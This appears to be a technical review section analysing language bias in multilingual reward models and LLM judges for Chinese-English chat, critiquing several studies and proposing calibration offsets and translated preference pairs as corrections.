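The per-token figure is hard to believe, because guessing at random among Llama 3.1's roughly 128,000 possible tokens would give only 11.8. Zhou and colleagues argue that the total is the right measure because every language version has the same content. Their argument is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out an effect of length.

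Their other measures are more convincing because they don't use token probabilities. URM-LLaMA scores each reply on five attributes, and the disagreement among these scores correlated at +0.73 with the average reward across languages. For two of the judges, the researchers sampled five written verdicts on each reply and measured how much they differed in meaning, which correlated with the score at +0.68 and +0.65. Uncertainty and generous scores are therefore probably linked, although correlations over 23 languages can't show that one causes the other.

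To test whether the language of a text still predicts its score once NLL is known, the researchers fitted two regressions, one with NLL alone and one with both NLL and language, for each of the 16 combinations of reward model and benchmark part. Adding language significantly improved the prediction in every combination except URM-LLaMA on Safety.

The additional variance in scores that language explained differed a lot between models. For Skywork-LLaMA on Chat-Hard, NLL alone accounted for 1.4% of the variance, and NLL and language together for 20.5%. For BTRM-Qwen on the same items, NLL alone accounted for 16.1%, and adding language raised this only to 18.0%.

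If uncertainty by itself raised scores, the more surprising replies should also score higher within a single language, but they didn't do so consistently. On Chat-Hard, BTRM-Qwen scored them higher in all 23 languages, while URM-LLaMA scored them lower in all 23.

Uncertainty explains even less for Chinese and English. They are the two least surprising languages for the base models of all the reward models except Skywork-Gemma. If uncertainty explained the scores, the gap would be small, with English slightly lower. It doesn't explain why BTRM-Qwen scored English higher in three of the four parts.

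### Subtracting an offset for each language

The simplest correction is to work out how far each language's average lies from the overall average and subtract the difference from every score in that language:

b̂(ℓ) = μ_ℓ − μ_global, and corrected score = score − b̂(ℓ)

Zhou and colleagues tested this correction on the four reward models in each of the four parts. The gap between the languages with the highest and lowest acceptance fell from an average of 33.4 points to 11.6. The average reduction per run was 60.9%. They also report that the correction removed all the differences between language averages, but this was guaranteed because the correction subtracts those differences from the same scores. New conversations would be a harder test, and the improvement on them would probably be smaller.

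One limitation of the correction is that languages differ in the spread of their scores as well as the average. After the correction, English scores had a standard deviation of 5.92, the largest of any language, while 17 of the languages were between 4.88 and 5.39. Suppose English and Chinese have the same average, with standard deviations of 5.9 and 5.1, and a team accepts only replies that score at least 5 points above it. If the scores follow bell curves, the team accepts 20% of the English replies and 16% of the Chinese ones. The relative difference is small when the threshold is near the average and grows as the threshold rises.

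A fixed offset also can't remove the item-specific differences between languages, which accounted for 10.8% of the remaining variance for BTRM-Qwen and 25.3% for Skywork-Gemma.

Finally, the right offset depends on the kind of prompt. Skywork-Gemma's English scores would have to come down for Reasoning and go up for Safety. The researchers calculated a separate offset for each part of the benchmark. A team can do the same only if it knows each prompt's category. Subtracting an offset is equivalent to setting a separate threshold for each language, and either method works only if the system identifies the language correctly.

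A fuller calibration would use more than the average score. *Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization* (2026) does this for a different kind of reward, which measures how similar a reply is to a reference text that may be in another language. The similarity scores of exact translations varied by language pair, so its developers collected scores for 30 translated pairs per language pair and for mismatched texts, including some chosen because they looked similar. The calibration can then place a new score between those that equivalent and unrelated texts usually get in those two languages. The same idea could work for a reward model, with good and bad replies in place of matched and mismatched texts.

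Researchers can also compare several evaluators and correct the ones that deviate. In *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges*, Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban (2026) estimate how far each evaluator's score in a language departs from what its own average and the language's average would predict, then subtract that amount from the score. On M-RewardBench items in seven languages, this raised a five-evaluator panel's agreement with human preferences from 68.7% to 76.6%. The method needs no human labels, but it can't detect a bias that all the evaluators share.

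For example, the judges' four Chat-Hard gaps are +0.35, −0.42, −0.26 and −0.27, which average −0.15. After the correction, every judge would have a gap of −0.15, so all of them would score Chinese higher. Removing a shared shift requires human labels or some other outside reference, as Mahmood and colleagues point out. For a pure comparison of translations, the reference can be the assumption that equal content deserves equal scores, which the simple offset uses.

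### Keeping the prompt and translating only the reply

These results all come from whole conversations, with the prompt translated too, so they don't show what happens when the policy answers a Chinese prompt in English. An offset calculated from whole conversations can even increase the policy's gain from switching to English. In the earlier example, a Chinese conversation scored 2.0, its English translation 1.2, and the English reply to the Chinese prompt 2.5. The offset would raise English scores by 0.8 relative to Chinese ones. If the system applied it according to the language of the reply, the English reply would score 3.3, and the gain from switching would grow from 0.5 to 1.3.

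The cultural study by Zhang and colleagues is closer to this case. For each of ten languages, the researchers took 100 questions about everyday cultural knowledge, kept the prompt in its original language and translated only the reply into the others. They then compared the score of each translated reply with the score of the reply in the prompt's language, using a consistency measure:

consistency = e^(−k·|Δ|)

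Δ is the difference between the two scores, and k sets how quickly consistency falls as the difference grows. A consistency near 1 means translating the reply hardly changed its score.

Consistency varied widely with the reward model and the language of the prompt. The models that did better on the study's cultural benchmark were generally more consistent. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B was most consistent with Chinese prompts. The researchers describe it as biased towards Chinese, and GRM-Llama3-8B and GRM-gemma2-2B as biased towards English.

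They hypothesize that the favoured language follows the base model's training data, which they say is mainly Chinese for Qwen3 and mainly English for Llama and Gemma. This is plausible, and the Skywork model gives it some support, since all its preference data was in English. But the three models also differ in several other ways, so comparing them is a weak test of the hypothesis.

The consistency measure makes the hypothesis harder to assess because it discards the sign of Δ. A reward model that scores English replies to Chinese prompts 1 point higher than the Chinese versions gets the same consistency as one that scores them 1 point lower. The first is a fault in most Chinese chat, where the developer wants Chinese replies to score higher. Likewise, high consistency on Chinese prompts means that the reply's language made little difference to the score, not that Chinese replies scored higher.

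Zhang and colleagues treat any drop in score for a change of language as undesirable, because some users need a reply in a different language from their prompt. That concern is fair only when the user has asked for the other language. The researchers also write that a language mismatch between prompt and reply always lowers the score, and they attribute this to training data in which the two share a language. If they are right about the drop, the mismatch term m is negative in these models. Training on same-language pairs can't directly produce that penalty, so it would have to come from the base model or from how the reward model generalises.

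The results for whole conversations don't fit the hypothesis well. The reward model built on Qwen mostly scored English higher, while the Skywork models built on Llama and Gemma mostly scored Chinese higher, the reverse of what the base models' training data would suggest. Zhou and colleagues found that two reward models with the same Llama base had fairly similar patterns across languages, with a correlation of 0.59, and that models with different bases were less alike. The base model may therefore affect these patterns without simply making the reward model favor the base model's main training language.

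The two studies also used different reward models and measured different gaps, so they don't strictly contradict each other. A better test would be to train reward models from several base models on the same preference data, then measure both the whole-conversation gap and the reply-only gap, keeping the sign of each.

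## Measuring whether an LLM judge prefers the English answer to the Chinese one

Developers have LLM judges choose the better of two replies, then train reward models or policies on those choices. If a judge prefers a reply because it is in English, that preference enters the training data wherever a pair contains one Chinese and one English reply. *Fairness or Fluency?* measures this preference by showing the same judge an English answer and an answer in another language.

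### Four ways to arrange a mixed pair

The researchers used MMMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions that professional translators had put into 14 languages, including Chinese. They dropped questions whose options were mostly formulas or numbers, which left 11,478 parallel questions per language. For each question, they paired the correct option with the next wrong one on the list (B if the answer was A, A if the answer was D). They gave the judge the question and the two options, and instructed it to reply with only "1" or "2".

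Five of the seven judges were general models: GPT-5.1, Llama 3.3 70B, Aya-Expanse-32B and two sizes of Qwen3. The other two, Prometheus-8x7B-v2.0 and the multilingual M-Prometheus-14B, were trained specifically for judging. All seven judges were instructed that the answer's language "should not be one of the aspects you consider", so a consistent preference for either language breaks the instruction, even though a developer of Chinese chat would usually want the judge to prefer Chinese.

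The question can be in English or the other language, and so can the correct answer, which gives four arrangements. The accuracies below, in percent, are invented:

| Question | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | Chinese | 92 | 90 |
| English | Chinese | English | 72 | 70 |
| Chinese | English | Chinese | 90 | 70 |
| Chinese | Chinese | English | 70 | 90 |

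The paper's measure of English preference, ENPref, is a difference between two of these accuracies:

ENPref = accuracy when the English answer is correct − accuracy when the Chinese answer is correct

The researchers calculate ENPref separately for each question language. With Chinese questions, Judge A chose the English answer in 90% of the pairs where it was correct and in 30% of those where it was wrong. Judge A was therefore right in 70% of the pairs where the Chinese answer was correct, and its ENPref is 90 − 70 = +20 points. The correct answer is in English exactly half the time, so Judge A chose English in 60% of pairs overall. In general, the share of English choices is 50% plus half of ENPref. A judge with no language preference would score zero, however accurate it was.

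Judge B has an ENPref of +20 with English questions and −20 with Chinese ones. It prefers the answer in the language of the question, while Judge A prefers English regardless. In reward-model terms, Judge A has a language term that favours English and Judge B has a mismatch penalty. A team needs to test with questions in both languages to tell the judges apart, because they look the same with English questions alone.

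ENPref can understate an accurate judge's preference for English. Suppose the log-odds of choosing an answer are the sum of a lead for being correct and a lead for being in English. Judge A's accuracies of 90% and 70% then imply leads of 1.52 and 0.67. Given two equally good answers, it would choose the English one 66% of the time. A better judge with the same lead for English but a lead of 3 for correctness would score 97.5% and 91%. Its ENPref would be only 6 points, yet it would also choose the English answer 66% of the time when the two were equally good. Exam questions have one right answer, whereas many pairs of chat replies are close in quality, and a language preference distorts a judge's choices most in those pairs.

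The researchers ran every comparison twice, swapping the positions of the answers, except with GPT-5.1, which they ran only in the original order because of budget limits. The effect of this depends on what the original order was. If the English answer always came first, a habit of picking the first answer would look like a preference for English. If the correct answer always came first, the habit would raise both accuracies and mostly cancel out.

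### Most judges favoured English, but not in the same way

When the question was in English, most judges preferred the English answer in most of the 14 comparisons. When the question was in the other language, Aya-Expanse-32B still preferred English for almost every language, as Judge A does, while M-Prometheus-14B preferred the answer in the question's language for almost every language, as Judge B does. Prometheus-8x7B's preference depended on the language. These results count languages, not individual pairs of answers, so Aya could prefer English in all 14 comparisons and still choose the other answer in a large minority of pairs.

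The paper's text gives no ENPref value for Chinese, and its scatter plot shows each language as a single point. This is enough to describe how these judges usually behave, but not to estimate how many Chinese answers a given judge would wrongly reject.

The paper also concludes that the answer's language matters more than the question's. For mixed pairs, it defines the "answer effect" as the average of the two ENPref values and the "question effect" as the drop in overall accuracy when the question is translated out of English. The answer effect was mostly positive. The question effect was negative in all the models for languages such as French and Portuguese, meaning the judges were more accurate when the question was in those languages.

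These two effects measure different things, and comparing them can mislead. Judge B's answer effect is zero because +20 and −20 average out, and its question effect is also zero. Yet changing the question from English to Chinese reverses its preference. M-Prometheus shows that this can happen. For labelling replies to Chinese prompts, the ENPref with Chinese questions is the relevant figure, and an average over both question languages is a poor substitute.

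For pairs in a single language, the paper's definitions need a correction. The text describes the question effect as the loss of accuracy from translating the question while the answers stay in English, but the printed Equations 1 and 2 have the subscripts the wrong way round. With the question's language written first, the definitions that match the text are:

question effect = accuracy(English, English) − accuracy(Chinese, English)

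answer effect = accuracy(English, English) − accuracy(English, Chinese)

If the researchers plotted the equations as printed, their finding for same-language pairs would reverse, with the question's language mattering more. The equations for mixed pairs match the text, so the error does not affect those results.

### Do judges simply prefer predictable text?

Earlier research found that LLM judges favour text that is predictable to them, including their own writing. Most models are trained on more English than any other language, so a preference for English could arise because English is more predictable to them. If so, making the Chinese answers more natural might be enough to remove the preference.

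Perplexity is the usual measure of predictability. For an answer of n tokens, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log P(token | question and preceding tokens))

and a lower value means that the model found the text more predictable. Exam options are awkward to measure this way, because a bare phrase may surprise a model that would have written a full sentence. The researchers therefore had each judge answer the question freely, then had GPT-4.1 rewrite the correct and the wrong option in the style of that answer, with identical wording around them. They calculated perplexity only over the words that differed. They also removed questions such as "Which of the following is true?", which nobody can answer without seeing the options.

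M-Prometheus-14B tended to choose the more predictable answer, but the correlation between the difference in perplexity and its preference was about −0.3 to −0.4, which accounts for only 9% to 16% of the variation in its preferences. At the same difference in perplexity, it was also more likely to choose an English answer when the other answer was in Chinese than when both were in English.

The researchers then predicted the preference from perplexity alone, and again from perplexity and language together. Adding language improved the prediction a lot for Yoruba and much less for Chinese, so perplexity explains the preference against Chinese better than it explains the preference against Yoruba.

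The remaining preference against Chinese may still matter even if language explains little of the variation in the judge's preferences, because the share of variation explained is a poor guide to how many choices change. Suppose half the pairs compare two English answers, half compare an English answer with a Chinese one, and language shifts the judge's preference by half a standard deviation. Language would explain only about 6% of the variation. But if the judge would otherwise have been evenly split on the English-Chinese pairs, the shift would raise the share of English choices from 50% to 69%.

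Two weaknesses in the perplexity measure could instead make the language effect look larger than it is. The first, which the researchers acknowledge, is that they couldn't check GPT-4.1's rewritten answers by hand, so the perplexities may be noisy. Noise would weaken the link between perplexity and preference, and more of the preference would then be attributed to language. The second is that perplexity is an average per token, and unfamiliar text splits into more tokens, which is why Zhou and colleagues used a total instead. Part of the language effect in *Fairness or Fluency?* could therefore be unfamiliarity that the average missed.

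### Studies that score one answer at a time

According to *Fairness or Fluency?*, earlier studies showed that judges scoring one answer at a time give higher scores to answers in languages with more training data, but three of the studies it cites are about something else. The claim would also contradict Zhou and colleagues, who found that answers in such languages, especially English, often get lower scores.

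*How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) tested five judges on correct answers in parallel versions of five datasets. It used Fleiss' kappa to measure how consistent each judge's verdicts were across languages, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. The paper gives the average as about 0.3, but the results in its main table average 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5. Agreement with the English verdict was particularly poor for languages with little training data, such as Telugu.

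Low agreement shows that scores change with the language, but not which language scores higher. Kappa also overstates the inconsistency when nearly every verdict is the same. GPT-3.5 correctly accepted 97.7% of the answers in a reading-comprehension set but had a kappa of only 0.14. At that acceptance rate, two language versions would get the same verdict about 95% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.14 means they did so about 96% of the time.

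Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Auto Evaluation for Assessing Multilingual LLMs*, tested something closer to chat, with 500 prompts and full replies in six languages, none of them Chinese. GPT-4o wrote each reply to deserve a particular score from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared the judges' scores with the intended ones. Llama 3.1 405B agreed less well with the intended scores in Telugu (0.51) than in German (0.66), where 1 is perfect agreement. This doesn't show that it scored Telugu replies too low, because a less accurate judge can err upwards or downwards. When the judges were wrong, they tended to be too generous, and the paper doesn't report that they were more generous in German or French.

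The third study, *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge under Multilingual, Multimodal and Multi-domain Constraints* (Padarha, Semenova and colleagues, 2025), covers judges that assess text about images in 12 languages. Its main finding is that judges' performance depends on the combination of task, language and model. This is again a result about performance, and it does not support a general rule that English gets higher scores.

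Only two of these tests come close to Chinese chat. Fu and Liu used a dialogue set of 996 conversations in Chinese, English, German and Italian, in which the judge assesses a human-written next line. GPT-4o's kappa was 0.37 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.24 for grades, but the study reports one average grade for all four languages. Zhou and colleagues used a benchmark whose chat part has longer replies and separate Chinese scores. Three of their four judges scored the Chinese version higher. Neither test gives a judge a Chinese question with one reply in Chinese and one in English.

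### Why one judge can favour opposite languages

A conflict remains between the judges that score English lower and the judges that choose English in a mixed pair. Different models can't be the whole explanation, because two judges took part in both studies and each of them changed sides:

| Judge | One translated conversation at a time | Mixed pair, question not in English |
|---|---|---|
| Aya-Expanse-32B | Chinese higher by 0.19 to 0.27 | English preferred for almost every language |
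| M-Prometheus-14B | English higher by 0.06 to 0.35 | Question's language preferred for almost every language |

The second column of results covers 14 languages, so Chinese could be an exception for either judge. If it isn't, the reversal must come from the design of the tests.

For M-Prometheus, the language mismatch between question and answer is enough to explain the reversal. Zhou and colleagues translated whole conversations, so their scores never involved a mismatch. A judge that slightly prefers English but penalizes a mismatch more would produce both results.

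The same explanation fails for Aya, which would have to like a mismatch. A likelier reason is that Zhou and colleagues scored only the worse reply from each pair. If a judge is less able to tell good from bad in Chinese, its Chinese scores will bunch towards the middle, so bad replies score too high and good ones too low. These invented scores show the effect:

| | Good answer | Bad answer |
|---|---|---|
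| English | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| Chinese | 3.9 | 2.4 |

In a study of bad answers alone, the judge would score Chinese 0.4 higher than English. In mixed pairs, the same judge leans slightly towards English, since a correct English answer leads a wrong Chinese one by 2.1 and a correct Chinese answer leads a wrong English one by 1.9. When Zhou and colleagues had Aya compare good and bad replies, it was less accurate in Chinese than in English, at 78.2% against 81.4% for chat and 79.9% against 83.3% for safety. This fits the prediction, but the difference is small, and nobody has checked the other half of the prediction, which is that Aya gives good Chinese replies lower scores than good English ones. Scoring the good replies in the same benchmark would settle this with little extra work.

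Awkward translation is a weaker explanation. The material in both studies was originally in English, so stilted Chinese could explain why a judge picks the English answer. But it should also have lowered the Chinese scores in the other study, where Aya's Chinese scores were higher than its English ones.

The language of the instructions may also have contributed to the conflict. Zhou and colleagues translated the instructions along with the conversation, whereas the prompt printed in *Fairness or Fluency?* is in English. It is unknown which way this difference shifts Aya's verdicts on Chinese, so it could explain part of the conflict or make it look smaller than it is.

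The length of the answers may matter more. An exam option is often a short phrase with no reasoning to assess, so a judge that can't identify the correct answer has little to go on except wording and language. A full chat reply also has explanations, structure and detail to assess. Presenting two answers side by side may itself change the outcome, since a judge might score an answer in an unfamiliar language higher when it appears alone than when it appears next to one in a familiar language.

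None of these studies separates the possibilities. An experiment could do so by having the same judge score full replies to Chinese questions one at a time, then choose between them in pairs. The replies would include good and bad ones in both languages, and the judge's instructions would stay in one language. Until someone runs this experiment, a team can't predict a judge's choices in mixed-language pairs from its scores for single conversations, or the scores from the choices.

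### Using a judge to label Chinese replies

The safest way to use a judge on Chinese data is to have it compare only replies in the same language, so that a preference for one language over another can't affect the result. A team can first set aside the replies that break its language rule, then use the judge to decide which of the remaining Chinese replies is better.

The judge still makes mistakes in Chinese. In the same-language part of *Fairness or Fluency?*, the judges were less accurate in Chinese than in European languages, including Italian, which has less text on the web. A reference answer might help. Doddapaneni and colleagues trained judges with and without one, and agreement with the intended scores was 0.06 to 0.09 higher with it in all six languages. The references were in English even though the replies were not. In French, the only language where the researchers tried a translated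 reference, the English one did slightly better. The experiment didn't include Chinese, so a team would have to check that the benefit carries over and that an English reference doesn't make the judge favour English replies.

Some pairs will still mix languages, for example when a team wants to know whether a correct English reply should beat a badly wrong Chinese one. The team should show the judge each of these pairs twice, with the positions swapped. If the judge chooses a different reply each time, the team can record a tie or pass the pair to a person. Swapping detects position bias but not language bias. A judge that prefers English will choose the English reply in both orders, so the label will look reliable.

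The rubric should also state the language rule, because a judge given no instruction about language will use its own preference. For an ordinary Chinese question, the wording could be: "The user expects a reply in Chinese. Treat a reply in another language as a serious fault, but prefer it to a Chinese reply that is unsafe or factually wrong." The second sentence should match the team's decision on how to trade quality against language. This wording is the opposite of the instruction in *Fairness or Fluency?*, which the judges there did not reliably follow. Before relying on it, the team can run the fixed-prompt test to see whether the judge now prefers a good Chinese reply to its English translation.

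Asking a judge for a short explanation with each verdict may make it more consistent. Doing so raised GPT-4o's kappa in all four of Fu and Liu's comparisons, though three of the increases were tiny. They also recommend a majority vote among several judges. For yes-or-no verdicts on the dialogue set, the vote of three open models had a kappa of 0.41, slightly above the best of the three. For grades on the same set, the vote's kappa was 0.17, barely better than the worst model's and far below Aya's 0.30. Voting therefore gives some protection against picking a bad judge, but it won't remove a preference that most of the judges share.

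Only people who read both languages can tell whether the final labels are right. Mehrabi and colleagues conclude that a team must validate its judge and prompting strategy in each language before deployment. Many teams don't do this. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a survey, lists studies that never compared their judge with human labels.

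Overall agreement with the readers is not enough to show whether a judge favours English. Suppose that bilingual readers label 400 mixed pairs with Chinese prompts, and prefer the Chinese reply in 300 and the English reply in 100. The judge agrees with them on 240 of the 300 and 95 of the 100, so its overall agreement is 84%. But it agrees on 80% of the pairs where readers preferred Chinese and 95% of those where they preferred English, a gap of 15 points in favour of English. It picks the English reply in 155 pairs, compared with the readers' 100. A reward model trained on its labels would overestimate how often people who write in Chinese want English replies.

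Each pair needs more than one reader, since people disagree too. When native speakers scored replies for Doddapaneni and colleagues, their agreement was only 0.38 to 0.46 in the four languages reported. If the readers split on a pair, a judge that sides with one of them hasn't necessarily made a mistake. The team should calculate the two agreement rates on pairs where the readers agree, and check the split pairs separately to see whether the written language rule is unclear.

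## Correcting the preference data and the reward model

Hou and colleagues' 2024 account of ChatGLM, Zhipu AI's free chat service, appears to be the most detailed one published of a Chinese chat pipeline. It is old by the field's standards but covers every step of building the reward model. Annotators compared two replies to a prompt and picked one based on helpfulness and safety. Under their guidelines, unexpected mixing of Chinese and English made a reply less helpful, as did grammatical errors. The published rule doesn't mention replies written entirely in English.

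The ChatGLM team collected 221,866 comparisons. Its 32-billion-parameter reward model matched human choices on 65% of test pairs, and the 6-billion-parameter version on 59%. These scores are low, but human choices between two decent replies are hard to predict. On the Chatbot Arena votes that Frick and colleagues used, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B reached 62%, and a rule that always picks the longer reply reached 60%. The instruction about mixing languages could affect the ChatGLM reward model only through comparisons that included a mixed reply, and the paper doesn't give their number.

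Hou and colleagues report corrections for length and for unstable scores, but none for language. To correct for length, they grouped the pairs by the difference in length between the two replies, then evened out the winners within each group. If the longer reply won 700 pairs in a group and lost 300, dropping 400 of its wins would balance the group. Length then no longer predicts the winner. To keep the scores stable, they added a penalty to the reward model's loss:

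penalty = r(x, chosen)² + r(x, rejected)²

This pulls all scores towards zero. During reinforcement learning, they also subtracted the score of a reference reply, which they had generated for the same prompt beforehand:

reward = r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref) − β · log(π(y|x) / π_0(y|x))

Here π_0 is the model before reinforcement learning. The reward starts near zero, which made training steadier. But the subtraction shifts the scores of all replies to a prompt by the same amount, so it can't change which of two replies scores higher.

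### How a later Chinese team handled language

*Cheems* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) describes a Chinese preference dataset and a benchmark for Chinese reward models, with more explicit rules on language. Annotators scored each reply from 0 to 5 before ranking the replies. A reply in the "wrong language (non-Chinese)" scored 0, the same as a blank or harmful one. The team had GPT-4o label most of the dataset and told it to consider whether the replies used Chinese properly. They also filtered out replies with too many non-Chinese symbols, accepting that the filter would make mistakes on maths and code.

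The filter removes many English replies before anyone labels them, so the reward model's training data has few examples of an English reply losing to a Chinese one. A team that wants the reward model to learn the rule for language choice should keep some of the English replies and label them as losers.

The scoring rule also requires Chinese rather than the language the user asked for. Read literally, it gives 0 to a correct English translation that a Chinese user requested. Wen and colleagues' separate guidelines for different kinds of prompt may cover such cases. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) includes a judging prompt with a safer first rule, that the answer should be in the language of the instruction unless the instruction explicitly requests another.

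Like the ChatGLM team, Wen and colleagues balanced their data for length. They don't describe balancing it for language.

### Where the fault can enter

The best-supported cause of language bias is a lack of preference pairs whose two replies are in different languages. This allows a reward model to favour one language but doesn't make it do so. Common ways of building multilingual data leave such pairs out. For example, *MPO* (2025), a method for multilingual safety training, uses Google Translate to translate English prompts along with their preferred and rejected replies, so both replies in each resulting pair are in the same language.

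Preference data is also mostly English. According to *mR3* (2025), which describes a family of multilingual reward models, a release of 140,000 Chatbot Arena votes is 52% English and 5% Chinese. It is less clear that this does harm. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, tested it directly. They took 86,000 English preference pairs, machine-translated them into four languages, and trained a separate reward model on each version. The content was therefore the same and only the language differed. These are the accuracies, in percent, on a Chinese translation of RewardBench:

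| Base model | Training language | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | English | 54.7 | 64.0 | 82.6 | 79.3 | 70.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Chinese | 68.7 | 59.9 | 81.2 | 52.6 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | English | 58.7 | 67.8 | 84.3 | 78.2 | 72.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Chinese | 69.8 | 64.7 | 81.8 | 61.3 | 69.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | English | 55.0 | 66.2 | 85.7 | 75.8 | 70.7 |
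| Qwen2.5 7B | Chinese | 67.9 | 61.6 | 84.8 | 64.1 | 69.6 |

Models trained on English data score higher on average, mainly because of their Reasoning results. On Chat, the part closest to ordinary conversation, they score 11 to 14 points lower and are not far above chance. The English-trained Llama model scored 92.5% on the same part of the benchmark in English.

Reward models trained on Spanish, Italian or Korean also beat the English-trained ones on Chinese Chat for all three base models, and with Qwen2.5 7B they all beat the Chinese-trained one too. These results count against the idea that Chinese chat needs Chinese training data. One possible explanation is that models trained on translated text are better at ranking translated text. The Spanish results don't fit this well, since English training data gave the better Spanish Chat scores with both 3B models.

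Hong and colleagues also used the reward models to pick training pairs for a chat model. Pairs picked by the English-trained reward model worked better than pairs picked by the target-language one in every language except Chinese, where the two tied. These are all same-language tests, so they don't show whether English-heavy data makes a reward model favour English replies.

Translated Chinese data may also contribute to the bias. Wen and colleagues trained reward models on existing datasets and tested them on the two parts of their Chinese benchmark, one with prompts from public datasets and the other with instructions from real users. Training on HH-RLHF, an English dataset, gave accuracies of 75.3% and 74.0% on the two parts, while training on HH-RLHF-cn, a Chinese version of it, gave 70.4% and 64.6%. The two versions may also differ in size and cleaning, but the result is a reason not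 to assume that translated data is as good as the English original. If stilted Chinese replies are paired with natural English ones, they will tend to lose, and the reward model may learn to penalize Chinese rather than stilted writing.

Machine labels can pass on a judge's preference for English, and they are also less accurate in Chinese generally. A reward model trained on the GPT-4o labels in the *Cheems* data scored 77.8% and 74.3% on the two parts of the benchmark, while one trained on the much smaller set of human labels scored 85.2% and 82.3%. Part of that lead comes from the benchmark using the same human labelling procedure. Using a reward model trained on the human labels to filter the GPT-4o labels raised the scores to 83.7% and 82.1%. No one appears to have tested whether a judge's preference for English carries over into a reward model trained on its labels.

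Annotators might also see English answers as more expert, especially on technical subjects. This is a guess, since neither Hou and colleagues nor Wen and colleagues report testing it. A team could check by showing the same answer in Chinese to some bilingual annotators and in English to others, and asking how expert it sounds.

The base model probably also plays a part, since Zhou and colleagues found similar language patterns in two reward models with the same Llama base. Hong and colleagues found that preference training in English changed the base model's internal representations of different languages less than training in the other four languages did. This smaller change may be why English data transfers so well, but it would also leave any language preference in the base model intact.

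### Low accuracy in Chinese is a separate problem

Public reward models do worse on the *Cheems* benchmark than on the English RewardBench. The four reward models that Zhou and colleagues studied, or close versions of them, are all on its list, with these accuracies in percent:

| Reward model | RewardBench (English) | Chinese, public prompts | Chinese, real users' instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
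| BTRM-Qwen-2-7B | 83.2 | 70.8 | 64.7 |
| URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | 92.9 | 72.2 | 69.6 |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | 93.8 | 75.4 | 74.8 |
| Skywork-LLaMA-3.1-8B | 93.1 | 72.1 | 69.0 |

Wen and colleagues attribute the drop to a weakness in Chinese. That surely explains some of it, but the two benchmarks also differ in difficulty. The 75% in Chinese isn't low compared with Skywork-Gemma's 57% agreement with the Chatbot Arena votes used by Frick and colleagues, more than half of which were on English prompts.

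The reward model that Wen and colleagues trained on their own data scored 85.7% and 83.2% on the Chinese parts and 91.9% on RewardBench, so better Chinese data need not lower English performance much. The preference for one language over the other still needs a separate correction.

### Adding pairs that differ only in language

The most direct fix is to add pairs that each contain a reply and its translation, with the version in the correct language marked as preferred. The language rule determines which version that is, so annotators don't need to vote on the new pairs, and a bilingual reviewer only needs to check the translation.

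The main risk is that the reward model learns "Chinese is good" when it should learn "match the request". Suppose a team adds such pairs for Chinese questions only, and the reward model learns to score the English translation 3 points lower. In the three-term sum, that fixes b(English) − b(Chinese) + m at −3, but it doesn't fix the parts. All three of these reward models fit the new pairs equally well:

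| b(English) − b(Chinese) | Mismatch term m | English reply minus Chinese reply, Chinese question | English reply minus Chinese reply, English question |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| −1.5 | −1.5 | −3 | 0 |
| 0 | −3 | −3 | +3 |

The reward model in the top row would push a policy to answer English users in Chinese. The one in the middle row no longer scores replies to them differently based on language. Adding ordinary English pairs doesn't help, because both responses are in English and the language term cancels.

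The fix is to also add English questions, with the English reply preferred to its Chinese translation by the same margin. Only the reward model in the bottom row fits both sets of pairs.

A reward model could still learn to match the language of the prompt and ignore what the user asks for. That gives the wrong result when a Chinese user wants an English answer. The full set therefore has four kinds of pair:

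| Prompt | Preferred reply | Rejected reply | Does "Chinese is good" get it right? | Does "match the prompt's language" get it right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 感冒了要吃抗生素吗？ | Chinese | English | Yes | Yes |
| Should I take antibiotics for a cold? | English | Chinese | No | Yes |
| 感冒了要吃抗生素吗？请用英文回答。 ("… Please answer in English.") | English | Chinese | No | No |
| Should I take antibiotics for a cold? Please answer in Chinese. | Chinese | English | Yes | No |

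With equal numbers of each, either shortcut is right only half the time. Some pairs should also put the request in the system prompt or an earlier turn, and the wording should vary. Otherwise the reward model may learn to detect explicit requests like 请用英文回答 ("please answer in English") but miss indirect ones like "my boss doesn't read Chinese".

The closest experiment, in *CroCo*, supports matching the preferred reply to the prompt's language, but it trained chat models directly and used European languages. Neither Hou and colleagues nor Wen and colleagues report training on pairs of a reply and its translation, so the argument for using such pairs in Chinese-English chat is based on how the loss works.

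As in the fixed-prompt test, half the originals should be in each language. Otherwise the reward model may learn to penalise translated-sounding text.

The size of the penalty for the wrong language also matters. If the right-language reply wins every time, the loss keeps pushing the two scores apart, though more and more weakly. ChatGLM's squared penalty on the scores limits this. With a weight of 0.1, the gap settles at about 1.6. Whatever the limit, a team should add some human-labelled pairs in which a good English reply beats a dangerous or badly wrong Chinese one. Without them, the reward model isn't trained to let a serious error outweigh the wrong language.

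There is no published figure for how many pairs are enough. A team could start with 1% of its data and keep doubling the share until the miss rate on held-out prompts stops falling.

### Adding pairs that differ only in stray English

Preference pairs for language mixing work the same way. The preferred reply contains 这个方案的性能很好, the rejected one contains 这个方案的performance很好, and the rest is identical. The ChatGLM annotation rule already penalised mixed replies, but in ordinary comparisons these replies often have other faults too. Wen and colleagues noticed that the Llama models in their pool were more prone to both mixing and nonsense. A reward model trained on those replies could learn to penalise the nonsense and ignore the mixing, whereas in these pairs the stray English word is the only difference it can learn from.

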